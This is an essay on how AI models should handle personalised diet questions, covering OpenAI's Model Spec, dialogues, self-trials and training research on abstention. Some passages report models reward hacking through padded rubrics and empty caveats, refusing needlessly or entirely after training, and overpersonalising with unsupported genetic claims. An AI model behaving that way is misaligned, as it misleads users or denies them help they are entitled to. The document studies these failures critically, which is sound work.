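Others would prefer a frank best guess with reasons, the kind a friend with medical training might give. This is useful and treats her as an adult who can disagree. But "I'd go low-carb" easily turns into "low-carb is best for your body", even though the reasons behind it are about groups of people.

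In a partial answer, the assistant declines to make the unsupported personal claim, explains why, and still gives the advice that the evidence supports. If that advice amounts only to "eat more vegetables", the user gets little more than an apology and general information. A good partial answer can include a frank best guess, as long as the assistant also explains what the guess is based on.

### What developers ask of their models

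OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks models to "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" on medical, legal and financial matters that a licensed professional would handle better, and to add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help.

OpenAI's examples show that this is less restrictive than it sounds. In one, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it says only that the model isn't a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals. The approved reply also declines to give direct financial advice, but it adds that broad index funds serve most people better than individual shares and offers to make the case for and against buying. This reply gives the user an average and helps with the decision, so it is close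 to a partial answer.

Another user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply explains that a drop in blood pressure usually causes this, lists possible reasons and describes when to see a doctor. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model just says "You have orthostatic hypotension", which is the medical name for that drop. The diagnosis may well be correct, but the model has stated a likely explanation as a fact about this person.

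Developers who build on OpenAI's models can override this rule, but users can't. For example, a company making software for clinics could let the model give more definite advice, but a user couldn't do so by typing "just tell me."

OpenAI has updated the Spec three times since then. In August 2026, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The request for "the exact diet for my body" contains such a premise. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about", and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

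The October 2026 version also covers personal data. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the instruction that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". For a diet question, most of a DNA report is context of this kind. A model should also keep what a user has told it separate from what it has inferred.

None of this settles whether an assistant should name a diet. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The diet question is difficult because honesty could justify declining to name a diet, while helpfulness could justify naming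 one.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred its customers from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some tailored advice, such as how to fit a week's dinners to a budget, needs no licence, but setting a potassium limit for someone with kidney disease is a job for a professional.

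In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has grounds for. Anthropic also treats failing to help as a real downside. Together, these principles favour a partial answer that includes a recommendation, although the constitution leaves a lot to the model's judgment.

Published rules describe how developers want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and gave GPT-4.1 an average of 79 per cent for following OpenAI's rules, but a lower score on the rule about regulated advice. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT.

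### What would a test have to be worth?

A calculation with invented figures shows when it makes sense to recommend the option that does best on average. Diet A leads to 1 kg more weight loss than diet B on average, but the difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. If that variation follows a bell curve, B is better for about 25 per cent of people.

An assistant that recommends A to everyone gives up little on average, even though some people would do better on B. If a perfect test could identify all of those people and they switched to B, the average improvement across everyone would be only 0.23 kg. Most people would stay on A, and many of those who switched would benefit little because the two diets suit them almost equally well.

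Real tests are imperfect. Let d be the average advantage of A, and let s be the test's correlation with the true individual difference, multiplied by the SD of that difference. The advantage of A that the test predicts then varies between people around an average of d, with an SD of s. The assistant should recommend B only to people for whom the predicted advantage is negative. Compared with giving everyone A, the average gain is

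gain = s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. Φ(−d/s) is therefore the share of people whom the test moves to B.

With a correlation of 0.3, s is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 kg, and

gain = 0.45 × 0.0338 − 1 × 0.0131 ≈ 0.002 kg.

The test would change the advice for only about 13 people in 1,000. They would gain about 160 g each, which averages about 2 g per person across all 1,000.

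The result depends heavily on how far ahead A is:

| Average advantage of A | People who do better on B | Gain from a perfect test | Gain from a test with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 50% | 0.60 kg | 0.18 kg |
| 0.25 kg | 43% | 0.48 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 0.5 kg | 37% | 0.38 kg | 0.03 kg |
| 1 kg | 25% | 0.23 kg | 0.002 kg |

If the diets tie on average, choosing by even a weak test gains 0.18 kg, because the test result doesn't have to outweigh an average advantage. But the gain is zero if the correlation is zero, as it may well be for the gene patterns in DIETFITS.

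A test can also do harm if people use it instead of the average. Suppose a company ignores the 1 kg advantage of A and uses a DNA test to send half its customers to each diet. If the test is worthless, the half sent to B lose 1 kg less than they would have on A, which reduces the average weight loss across all customers by 0.5 kg. Even a test with some predictive value, with a correlation of 0.3, would reduce it by 0.32 kg. Most of the people it sent to B would have done better on A.

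The average is often the best personal advice available. When the average advantage is twice s, the test adds less than 1 per cent of s. The assistant can then recommend A to a healthy user without claiming to know anything about her body, but it should still tell her that some people do better on B.

When the averages are close and no test has proved itself, she should choose by taste, cost and what she can keep up. DIETFITS is roughly such a case, with a difference of 0.7 kg that could be zero. Adherence can easily outweigh a gap of that size. Suppose A would bring a loss of 5 kg and B a loss of 4 kg, but only if she keeps to the diet, and that a diet she abandons does nothing. If she has a 60 per cent chance of keeping to A and a 90 per cent chance of keeping to B, she can expect to lose 3.0 kg by choosing A and 3.6 kg by choosing B. (A trial average that counts the people who gave up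 already includes ordinary levels of adherence, so the assistant should adjust it only for something unusual about her, such as hating most of the food on diet A.)

The calculation covers one outcome and treats every kilogram alike, so it doesn't fit a choice where one option could seriously injure a few people. For example, the gene test for abacavir is worth having even though few patients would react to the drug.

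### Trying both options

When two options do equally well on average and the outcome appears quickly, the assistant can offer to help the user plan an N-of-1 trial. These trials suit outcomes that change within hours or days and that the user can measure often, such as bloating, hunger before lunch, headaches, sleep and glucose after a meal. They are not suited to slow outcomes such as long-term weight loss and disease prevention.

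Suppose a user wants to know whether oats or eggs keep her fuller until lunch. She rates her hunger from 0 to 10 just before lunch each day. In every pair of days she eats each breakfast once, tossing a coin to decide which comes first. Pairing the days spreads a stressful fortnight across both breakfasts, and the coin toss keeps her from saving the eggs for easy days.

Two or three switches are too few. If the breakfasts make no difference, the same one will still win all of three pairs a quarter of the time. It will win all of six pairs only about 3 per cent of the time, so six pairs are a sensible minimum for finding a large difference. For smaller ones, a standard rule of thumb is

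days on each option ≈ 16 × (SD of daily ratings / difference she wants to detect)².

This gives her about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If her ratings after the same breakfast have an SD of 2 points, she needs 16 days on each breakfast to detect a 2-point difference, or about a month in all. A 1-point difference takes 64 days on each, or about four months in all, and many people would reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth that much record-keeping.

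She also needs a washout, which is enough time for the effect of one option to fade before she measures the other. For breakfasts, a night is usually enough. If the effects last longer, she can use blocks of several days or weeks and ignore the first part of each. An option whose effects last for months is unsuitable for this kind of test.

Before the first breakfast, she should fix the number of pairs and decide to stop early only for harm, such as faintness or another symptom she has listed in advance. Stopping because one breakfast has pulled ahead makes the result unreliable. If she stops as soon as one is three wins ahead, she will find a "winner" within 12 pairs about three times in four, even if the breakfasts are equally filling.

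Even a careful trial has limits. She knows what she is eating, so her expectations may affect her ratings, and a breakfast that keeps her full isn't necessarily healthier.

Some people shouldn't experiment on themselves like this, and the assistant has to ask whether the user is one of them before it offers a plan. Scoring food and hunger every day could make an eating disorder worse. Pregnant women, children and people with kidney disease need professional supervision for any substantial change of diet, and so does anyone who takes insulin or another drug that can cause low blood sugar. People with coeliac disease or a serious food allergy shouldn't test the food that harms them, and nobody should stop and restart a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's involvement.

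### Pairing a model with a trial

In a January 2026 paper, Konigorski and colleagues argue that AI models cannot replace N-of-1 trials, and propose combining the two. A model trained on health data would rank the options for a person and estimate the chance that each is the best. The person would then test the promising options in an N-of-1 trial, and the results would update the model's estimates for that person.

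In their invented example, a patient called Alice has 12 migraine days a month. The model gives regular sleep a 32 per cent chance of being her best option, magnesium 30 per cent, cutting caffeine 23 per cent and the drug propranolol 15 per cent. Options above 25 per cent qualify for testing, so Alice tries magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo for two weeks at a time, twice each in random order, and keeps a headache diary. The invented results show a 90 per cent probability that magnesium prevents at least two migraine days a month, and a 70 per cent probability that regular sleep does.

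The ranking is a good example of honest output because it gives even the leading option only about a one in three chance of being the best. But the trial is probably too short. If Alice has the same independent 40 per cent chance of a migraine each day, luck alone would typically move the difference between magnesium and placebo by about 1.8 days per two-week period, while the benefit she hopes for is only about 0.9 days. For the trial alone to justify 90 per cent confidence, she would need about six or seven fewer migraine days a month on magnesium than on placebo. With a smaller improvement, much of the confidence would have to come from the model's starting estimate, which describes other people. Alice would also know whether she was keeping regular hours, which a placebo pill can't conceal.

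The safety rules are more convincing. Konigorski and colleagues would let people test lifestyle changes and supplements after informed consent, require clinical oversight for common medicines, and rule out self-experiments with surgery or chemotherapy. A trial would end if symptoms exceeded a preset severity. The system would also check each suggestion against the person's contraindications and keep the raw data on her device.

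The paper also suggests running such trials on the assistant itself, for example by comparing replies with and without memory, and judging them partly by user satisfaction and engagement. That could backfire for health advice, because a flattering claim about her body might score highest. The paper has no results from real patients, so the combination is only a plausible idea for now.

### "Just tell me"

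The user asks for the exact diet for her body, and mentions her dislike of fish, her two cooking days and her tight budget. The assistant could reply:

"I can't work out an exact diet from these, and neither can anyone else yet. The largest trial of using DNA to choose between low-carb and low-fat diets found no clear benefit, and you haven't repeated the same meals often enough to rank them by your glucose readings. Both diets worked about equally well over a year, so you can pick the one you'd be happier to keep eating. Before I suggest a plan, do you have any medical conditions, take any medicines, or have a history of eating disorders? Are you pregnant or planning to be? Any of these could change my answer."

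The assistant states the limit first because that answers her question. It adds "Neither can anyone else" because otherwise she may look for a better model or buy another test. It then asks about her health before giving her a plan she can use, since an established effect modifier could overturn the plan. It doesn't go through her gene variants one by one because that would make them seem relevant.

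She replies that none of these apply. She objects that she paid $200 for the test, which classified her as a "carb-sensitive type", and asks which diet the result supports.

"The low-carb suggestion in your report is the company's interpretation, and I wouldn't base your decision on it. Researchers tested one gene-based rule like this in a trial of 609 people, and those on their 'matching' diet didn't lose significantly more weight than those on the other one. Low-carb is still a reasonable choice if you enjoy eating that way, but this result isn't a good reason to give up bread if you'd miss it."

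The assistant tells her what the report recommends, because she asked and it would be evasive not to answer, but it keeps the company's claim separate from its own view. It says "one gene-based rule like this" because the company may use other genes. The assistant's view of the evidence hasn't changed, because the price of a test doesn't show whether it works.

She loses patience. "Stop hedging. If you had to pick one, which would it be? Just tell me."

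"I'm picking low-fat because it's cheap, works with two cooking days and needs no fish. You could make a big pot of lentil and vegetable soup on Sunday and a chicken and bean stew on Wednesday, with oats for breakfast and fruit for snacks. I'd say the same to someone with different genes and your kitchen. You could try it for four weeks and switch to low-carb if you're hungry or bored, since on average you'd give up very little."

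The assistant should give in here, because she is now asking for a decision. She has a right to one, and refusing again would only be stubborn. The recommendation becomes firmer without any stronger claim about her body. Mentioning someone with different genes shows her what the advice depends on, and the four-week review limits the harm if the guess is wrong. If the assistant had known that she loved eggs and hated lentils, it should have recommended low-carb just as readily.

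If she asks what to do with the glucose sensor, the assistant could offer to help her compare two breakfasts over several weeks. It should add that a lower reading hasn't been shown to make a healthy person healthier.

After this, it can stop repeating the limit. A shopping list doesn't need a paragraph about DIETFITS.

### When declining is the mistake

Suppose she had answered the health questions by saying that she takes warfarin. An assistant that went on telling her nobody can say what suits her body would now be wrong, and possibly dangerous. It should say something like:

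"That changes my answer. Low-carb plans often replace bread and pasta with leafy greens, which are rich in vitamin K, and vitamin K works against warfarin. I recommend keeping the amount of vitamin K you eat steady from week to week. I also recommend telling the clinic that checks your blood before you change your diet, because they may want to test you more often."

The assistant is right to make a definite claim about her in particular, because the biology is well understood and she has said that she takes the drug. Someone who injects insulin needs an equally firm warning that her blood sugar can fall dangerously low if she cuts carbohydrate sharply but keeps the same dose, and that she should agree a plan with her prescriber before changing her diet.

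Sometimes the right answer is the same for everyone, and the assistant should give it plainly. It should tell a woman who is planning a pregnancy and has the common MTHFR variant that folic acid works for her too. It should not reply that the evidence about her genes is uncertain, because she could then think that the websites warning against folic acid may be right.

Sending her to a doctor is also sometimes the most useful thing an assistant can do. If bread makes her bloated and she wonders about coeliac disease, she should have a blood test before she gives up gluten, because the test can miss the disease in people who have already stopped eating it. The referral helps because a doctor can test for the disease, and the assistant can explain why the test should come first.

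### Would a false story do more good?

Someone could object that a personal story motivates people even if it is untrue. If hearing "this diet fits your genes" keeps someone on a sensible diet for a year, they may lose several kilograms more than if the assistant had been honest.

This argument has some merit. In the false-feedback experiment by Turnwald and colleagues, invented genetic results changed how people's bodies responded to exercise and food. Adherence also matters more than most tests do. If a false story raised her chance of keeping to a diet from 60 to 66 per cent, and the diet took 5 kg off those who kept to it, she could expect to lose an extra 0.3 kg. That is about 150 times the benefit of using the weak but real test when one diet leads by 1 kg.

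But the motivating effect on weight is still an assumption, and the Food4Me results give it little support. Believing the story could also harm her. If the diet fails, she has a false reason to keep going or to blame herself, and she may pay for supplements that "match" the same genes or pass the advice on to her sister. She would also have less reason to trust a true warning about her body later.

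Even if the story worked, the assistant would be deciding for her that weight loss matters more than knowing the truth. In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may raise considerations she has overlooked, but the decision is hers. If a user asks for encouragement, the assistant can give plenty without inventing anything. It can tell a personal story that is true, such as "You only cook twice a week, so I've built this around two big pots".

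### Does an honest limit sound evasive?

A more practical worry is that users will think an assistant is avoiding their question when it says the evidence gives only an average. Many have met chatbots that use disclaimers to avoid answering, and OpenAI has been trying to reduce these disclaimers. Its release notes for September 2025 describe a move from refusals to "safe completion", which aims to give as much help as is safe. In March 2026 it reported reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, partly in response to user feedback. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also describes an October 2026 update to GPT-6 for free users that aimed for more concise and less flattering answers.

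Shorter answers are mostly welcome, but a developer who trims caveats could easily remove the one sentence the user needs. The developer can cut "AI can make mistakes" but has to keep "You can't tell from your DNA results which of these diets will work better."

A reply is evasive if she finishes it without knowing what to do or why, as with "it depends on many factors, so consult a dietitian." The reply "I can't choose by your genes, but I'd choose low-fat for your budget" declines more explicitly, but it isn't evasive because it gives her a choice and a reason. Releasebot reports that since November 2026, developers have been able to let OpenAI's models search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, which makes it easier for her to check the reasons.

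Some users will still prefer an app that gives them an exact number. A developer that cares about accuracy may lose them, and better wording can't entirely prevent that.

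## How can a model be trained to stop at what the evidence supports?

A developer needs a model that writes good replies for any user and any trait, including traits nobody thought of in advance.

Suppose a model has a sensible weight-loss plan for a healthy woman. It should be trained to change the plan if she adds that she takes warfarin, an established effect modifier, but not if she adds that a DNA report lists her as "carb-sensitive". In both cases, it should be trained to tell her whether the detail changed its advice, and why. It can still adjust the menu for practical reasons, such as by leaving out fish.

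Developers can already train a model to abstain, usually by teaching it to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. But this training treats a reply as a single answer that is right, wrong or withheld, and the woman with the DNA report needs a partial answer. If the training counts "I don't know" as the ideal reply, it gives the highest score to a reply that doesn't help her plan her meals. If she takes warfarin, the model should above all avoid saying too little.

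### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring therefore determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

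q − k(1 − q).

This is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, answering pays only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should state the required confidence in their instructions, so that a model knows when to abstain. (It pairs 75 per cent with a penalty of 2, but by this formula a penalty of 2 gives 67 per cent.)

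*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty for wrong answers can lose its effect during training. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight replies are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. After the division, right replies get +1 and wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that a mistake is nine times worse in the second case. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

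He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the scores at high confidence targets to keep training stable. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow the target set in the prompt. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, abstentions rose from about 19 to 49 per cent of questions, and the accuracy of the model's answers rose from 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target. On a test of obscure facts, where the model knew only about 5 per cent of the answers, it missed its targets by 38 percentage points on average.

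A single confidence threshold also can't suit every kind of statement. A model that needs 75 per cent confidence before it mentions coeliac disease would not mention it to most people who should have the blood test. The model should therefore also lose points when it omits a needed warning. Suppose it earns 1 point for a needed warning, loses 1 for a needless one, and loses 8 for omitting a needed one. It should then give the warning whenever the chance that the warning is needed exceeds 10 per cent.

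### No answer key for one person

This arithmetic works only if someone can check whether an answer was right, but "a low-carbohydrate diet suits your genes" can't be checked for one user because nobody can observe an individual response.

Scoring the claim by what happens to her weight could reward the model for a claim with no evidence behind it. In the invented diet trial used earlier, about 80 in 100 dieters lose some weight. If the model tells all of them that the diet fits their genes, and the developer counts any weight loss as a success, the claim is marked right about 80 per cent of the time. Even with a penalty of 3, it earns an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so training would reinforce it.

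The score has to compare the claim with the evidence instead. A reviewer can check whether good trials show that certain gene variants change which diet works better, without knowing how this user will do on either diet. In the formula, q is then the chance that the evidence supports the claim.

Researchers have built answer keys like this for average effects. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) draws questions from the conclusions of systematic reviews and attaches the relevant trials to each one. The possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". The last two need to be separate. POINTS, for example, found no clear benefit from matching diets to genes but couldn't rule one out, so "uncertain" would be the better label.

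An answer key for personal advice would need different questions, such as whether trials have confirmed an interaction between a gene variant and a diet. For most traits, the correct answer would be "uncertain" or "never tested".

### Rewarding "I don't know" on medical questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know".

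If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The second column below gives this threshold, and the other columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
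| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain much of the pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Before training, it had got only 47 per cent right, well below the 65 per cent it needed for answering to score as well as abstaining.

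But the reward alone doesn't justify refusing everything. At a reward of 0, Granite still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right, which would have been accurate enough to justify answering at 0.3 as well. A model can get stuck in blanket refusal because once all its replies to a question are "I don't know", they get the same score, and GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from.

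Qwen did better. Before training, it got 67.5 per cent of answers right and 32.5 per cent wrong. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell to 10.3 per cent, but right answers also fell by 19.5 points. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net score per 100 questions rises only from 35 to 38. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the score rises from −30 to 17. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall in wrong answers is too large to be chance.

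Jha and colleagues also tried training the models, before reinforcement learning, on exam questions in which they had replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know". Qwen then abstained on 21 per cent of the test questions, but only 65 per cent of its remaining answers were right, a slightly smaller share than before any training, so it had learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. With reinforcement learning alone and a reward of 0.3, 82 per cent of the answers it gave were right.

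By contrast, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing for the reward to reinforce. Similarly, rewarding partial answers would not teach a model to give them if it never writes any to begin with, however large the reward.

### Saying what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to abstain and then explain what made the question unanswerable. This is closer to a partial answer than a bare "I don't know", which gives the user no reason.

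The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B and first trained it on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems, about 30 per cent of which had no answer. For an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. For an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining lost 1.

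The test had about 2,900 questions in eight subjects. The table gives percentages before and after training, overall and for four of the subjects.

| Subject | Right answers to answerable questions | Needless refusals | Correct refusals of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 → 57.2 | 18.8 → 20.4 | 9.4 → 68.1 |
| Maths | 46.6 → 71.2 | 4.5 → 0.4 | 6.4 → 68.6 |
| Medicine | 39 → 43 | 5 → 11 | 0 → 53 |
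| Ethics | 95 → 87 | 0 → 8 | 8 → 31 |
| World knowledge | 42.5 → 37.0 | 21.5 → 39.0 | 20.5 → 58.5 |

The share of unanswerable questions that the model both refused and correctly explained rose from 0.6 to 55.1 per cent, which is impressive for such a small model. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, but mostly because of gains in maths, the main subject of the reinforcement learning. The model became less accurate in ethics and world knowledge, and in medicine it refused more than twice as many answerable questions as before.

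The penalty for needless refusals was essential, because without it the model refused 36.2 per cent of answerable questions. The penalty raises how likely a question must be to be unanswerable before abstaining is the better choice. If the model gets half of all answerable questions right and can always explain what is wrong with unanswerable ones, the penalty raises that threshold from 33 to 60 per cent.

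The model learned to give correct explanations mostly from the first round of training. When Liang and colleagues skipped that round, the model still refused 65.1 per cent of unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5 per cent correctly. Some of this may not need training, since Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, refused 66.2 per cent and explained 60.1 per cent when its prompt included five worked examples.

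This method could backfire on the diet question. In one test case, a patient's notes leave out the details needed to diagnose her worsening sight, so the model should ask for more information. A model that learns to do this every time may ask the woman with the DNA report to upload her full data file, even though the file couldn't show which diet is best for her. The training examples need to distinguish questions that more details from the user would help answer from questions that nobody can answer yet.

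### What developers could try next

Nobody appears to have trained an assistant specifically to stop overpersonalising diet advice. Several methods look promising, but researchers have tried them only on other problems.

| Method | Closest attempt so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubrics | Training on medical consultations | Criteria for claims about one person's response, written by dietitians and statisticians |
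| Paired examples | Training on patient cases built from clinical guidelines | Pairs that differ in one unsupported trait |
| Graded evidence | Training a model to quote its evidence | Grades for whether a trait changes the advice |
| Memory fixes | Tests on general, scientific, medical and moral questions | Filtering notes by whether they are established effect modifiers |

A rubric is a checklist with points for each criterion, and another model usually does the grading. Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer, so they seem well suited to partial answers, but a simple total lets a model make up for its worst mistake with points from other criteria. Suppose a reply earns 2 points for avoiding unsupported claims about the user's genes, and 1 point each for mentioning vegetables, fibre, exercise and sleep. A reply that invents a genetic reason and mentions all four gets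 4 points, while an honest reply that only recommends a vegetable soup gets 3.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in medicine. After training on summed rubrics, Qwen3-4B covered more of the rubric criteria in a health test, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, for getting the main decision right. Its replies were four times as long, and one advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. Even before training, naming a relevant item without analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. With a similar rubric for diets, a model could earn points by naming the user's gene variants.

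The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a reply earned points for a group only if it met all of them, and added conditions that cancelled the group's points. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score. For the diet question, one group could require the reply to make no claims based on her genes, explain why, and recommend a plan anyway. Reciting her variants as if they mattered would cancel the group's points.

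*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that all-or-nothing scoring sometimes leaves a model learning neither half of a task, when half credit for half the task would have taught it both. But half credit can also leave a model doing only the easier half. Recommending a diet is easy for today's models, so half credit for that alone probably wouldn't teach them to leave out the genetic claim. It would help to first train them on some partial answers that do both, as Liang and colleagues did with their explanations.

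It also matters who writes the rubric. A dietitian knows which medicines and conditions change the advice, and a statistician would notice that a study never tested the interaction between a gene and a diet. *EvoRubrics* (2026) generates criteria by machine, and some are good, such as a penalty for claiming that cutting out added sugar guarantees better ADHD symptoms. Another criterion rewards telling people to seek qualified advice for "personalized nutrition planning", which is sensible for a child on a restricted diet but would be an unhelpful referral for the DNA question.

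Training with off-the-shelf scoring models may make things worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to their own past questions, written with and without notes about them. They preferred the personalised reply in 45.0 per cent of the cases where they had a clear preference. In those same cases, a widely available scoring model chose the personalised reply 81.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 67.2 per cent of the time. Training on such scores would push an assistant to personalise far more than its users want. The researchers built a better predictor, which marks replies down for unwarranted personal assumptions, but they haven't yet trained an assistant with it. It also predicts only what people like, which may include false claims about their genes.

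A developer could train the model on paired examples, which repeat one question with a single detail changed each time. The original might come from a healthy woman choosing a diet. One copy adds her blood type, which should not change the advice, and another adds that she takes warfarin, which should. The model earns points only if it answers all three correctly. If each case earned points separately and nine in ten added details were irrelevant, a model could score 90 per cent by ignoring every added detail, including the warfarin.

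Current models need this kind of practice. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed in one fact about the patient. On average, the models got both cases right in 20.0 per cent of pairs, and the best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did so in 48.3 per cent. They were particularly poor at dropping a warning that no longer applied, even when they had identified the new fact.

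*MedGuideX* (2026) comes closest to testing this kind of training. It trained a model on patient cases built from clinical guidelines and on altered versions of those cases. Mixing the two kinds raised the model's scores on two medical tests by 2.1 and 3.1 points, more than either kind alone. Training on one kind and then the other made it worse than the original model on one of the tests. The gains are small. The altered facts were also ones that guidelines use, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn to ignore a useless gene test.

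A model could also state whether it has enough information before it gives advice. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for making this decision and then acting consistently with it. For diet advice, the model could label each detail as an established modifier, a preference or an unsupported trait before it writes the plan. A grader could then catch a reply in which the model calls the DNA result irrelevant but still cuts out bread because of it.

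A model that memorises which traits matter will go out of date when a new trial appears. It could instead look up each trait in a database that records the best trial, whether anyone has repeated it, and whether the result changes the advice. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for quoting the right evidence as well as for giving the right answer. It scores both by how closely the words match a reference. This measure is crude, because a quotation that leaves out "not" would score almost as well as the correct one.

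The grades are the important part, because a model can faithfully quote a paper that misdescribes a trial.

### Fixing the notes instead of the model

Some overpersonalising starts in the memory system, so developers can reduce it without retraining the model. Bensal and colleagues, whose tests showed memory systems preserving users' mistakes, tried three separate changes to Mem0: adding a warning that memories may contain misconceptions, having Mem0 also process the assistant's side of the conversation, and replacing the short notes with a summary of the whole conversation. The first two columns below show how often the model switched from a correct answer to the user's mistake.

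| Version | Moral questions | Science and medicine | Accuracy on a memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't make the system forget useful facts. But Bensal and colleagues don't recommend them for real products yet, because their version can't update an old summary when the user's situation changes. Someone who stopped taking warfarin in March could still get warfarin advice in June. Including the assistant's replies also often led Mem0 to record the correction as something the user believed.

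Hu and colleagues had less success with filters that check or condense memories before the model sees them. With GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the five methods improved scores for avoiding overpersonalisation by up to 20.0 per cent but lowered useful recall by as much as 8.5 per cent. The methods that kept recall stable improved those scores by at most 6.7 per cent. With every method, the model still did much worse than with no memory.

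These filters mostly check whether a note is relevant to the question. For health advice, a filter could check whether the note describes an established effect modifier. It would always let through the note about warfarin, but would let through the DNA report only if the user asks about it. The system would also need to store "she believes her genes require a low-carbohydrate diet" as a belief, with the assistant's correction beside it.

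### Caveats that carry no information

A model can also learn to sound careful without being careful. If a rubric gives points for acknowledging uncertainty, the model could earn them in every reply by adding "everyone is different, so results may vary".

Weak graders encourage this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with different graders and checked the results with three stronger ones. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical replies, the share of newly earned credits that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In about one in six wrongly credited cases, the reply made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the rubric required. In diet advice, the missing qualifier could be that the result applies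 to a group and not to her.

With a better grader, replies became more complete but less factually accurate and less concise, and judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model.

One remedy is to penalize needless caveats. If a caveat gains a point when the evidence is weak and loses nothing when it's strong, the model scores best by adding one to every reply. With a one-point penalty for needless caveats, adding one raises its expected score only when the evidence is more likely weak than strong. The training set therefore needs plenty of questions that deserve a firm answer, such as whether folic acid works for a woman with the common MTHFR variant.

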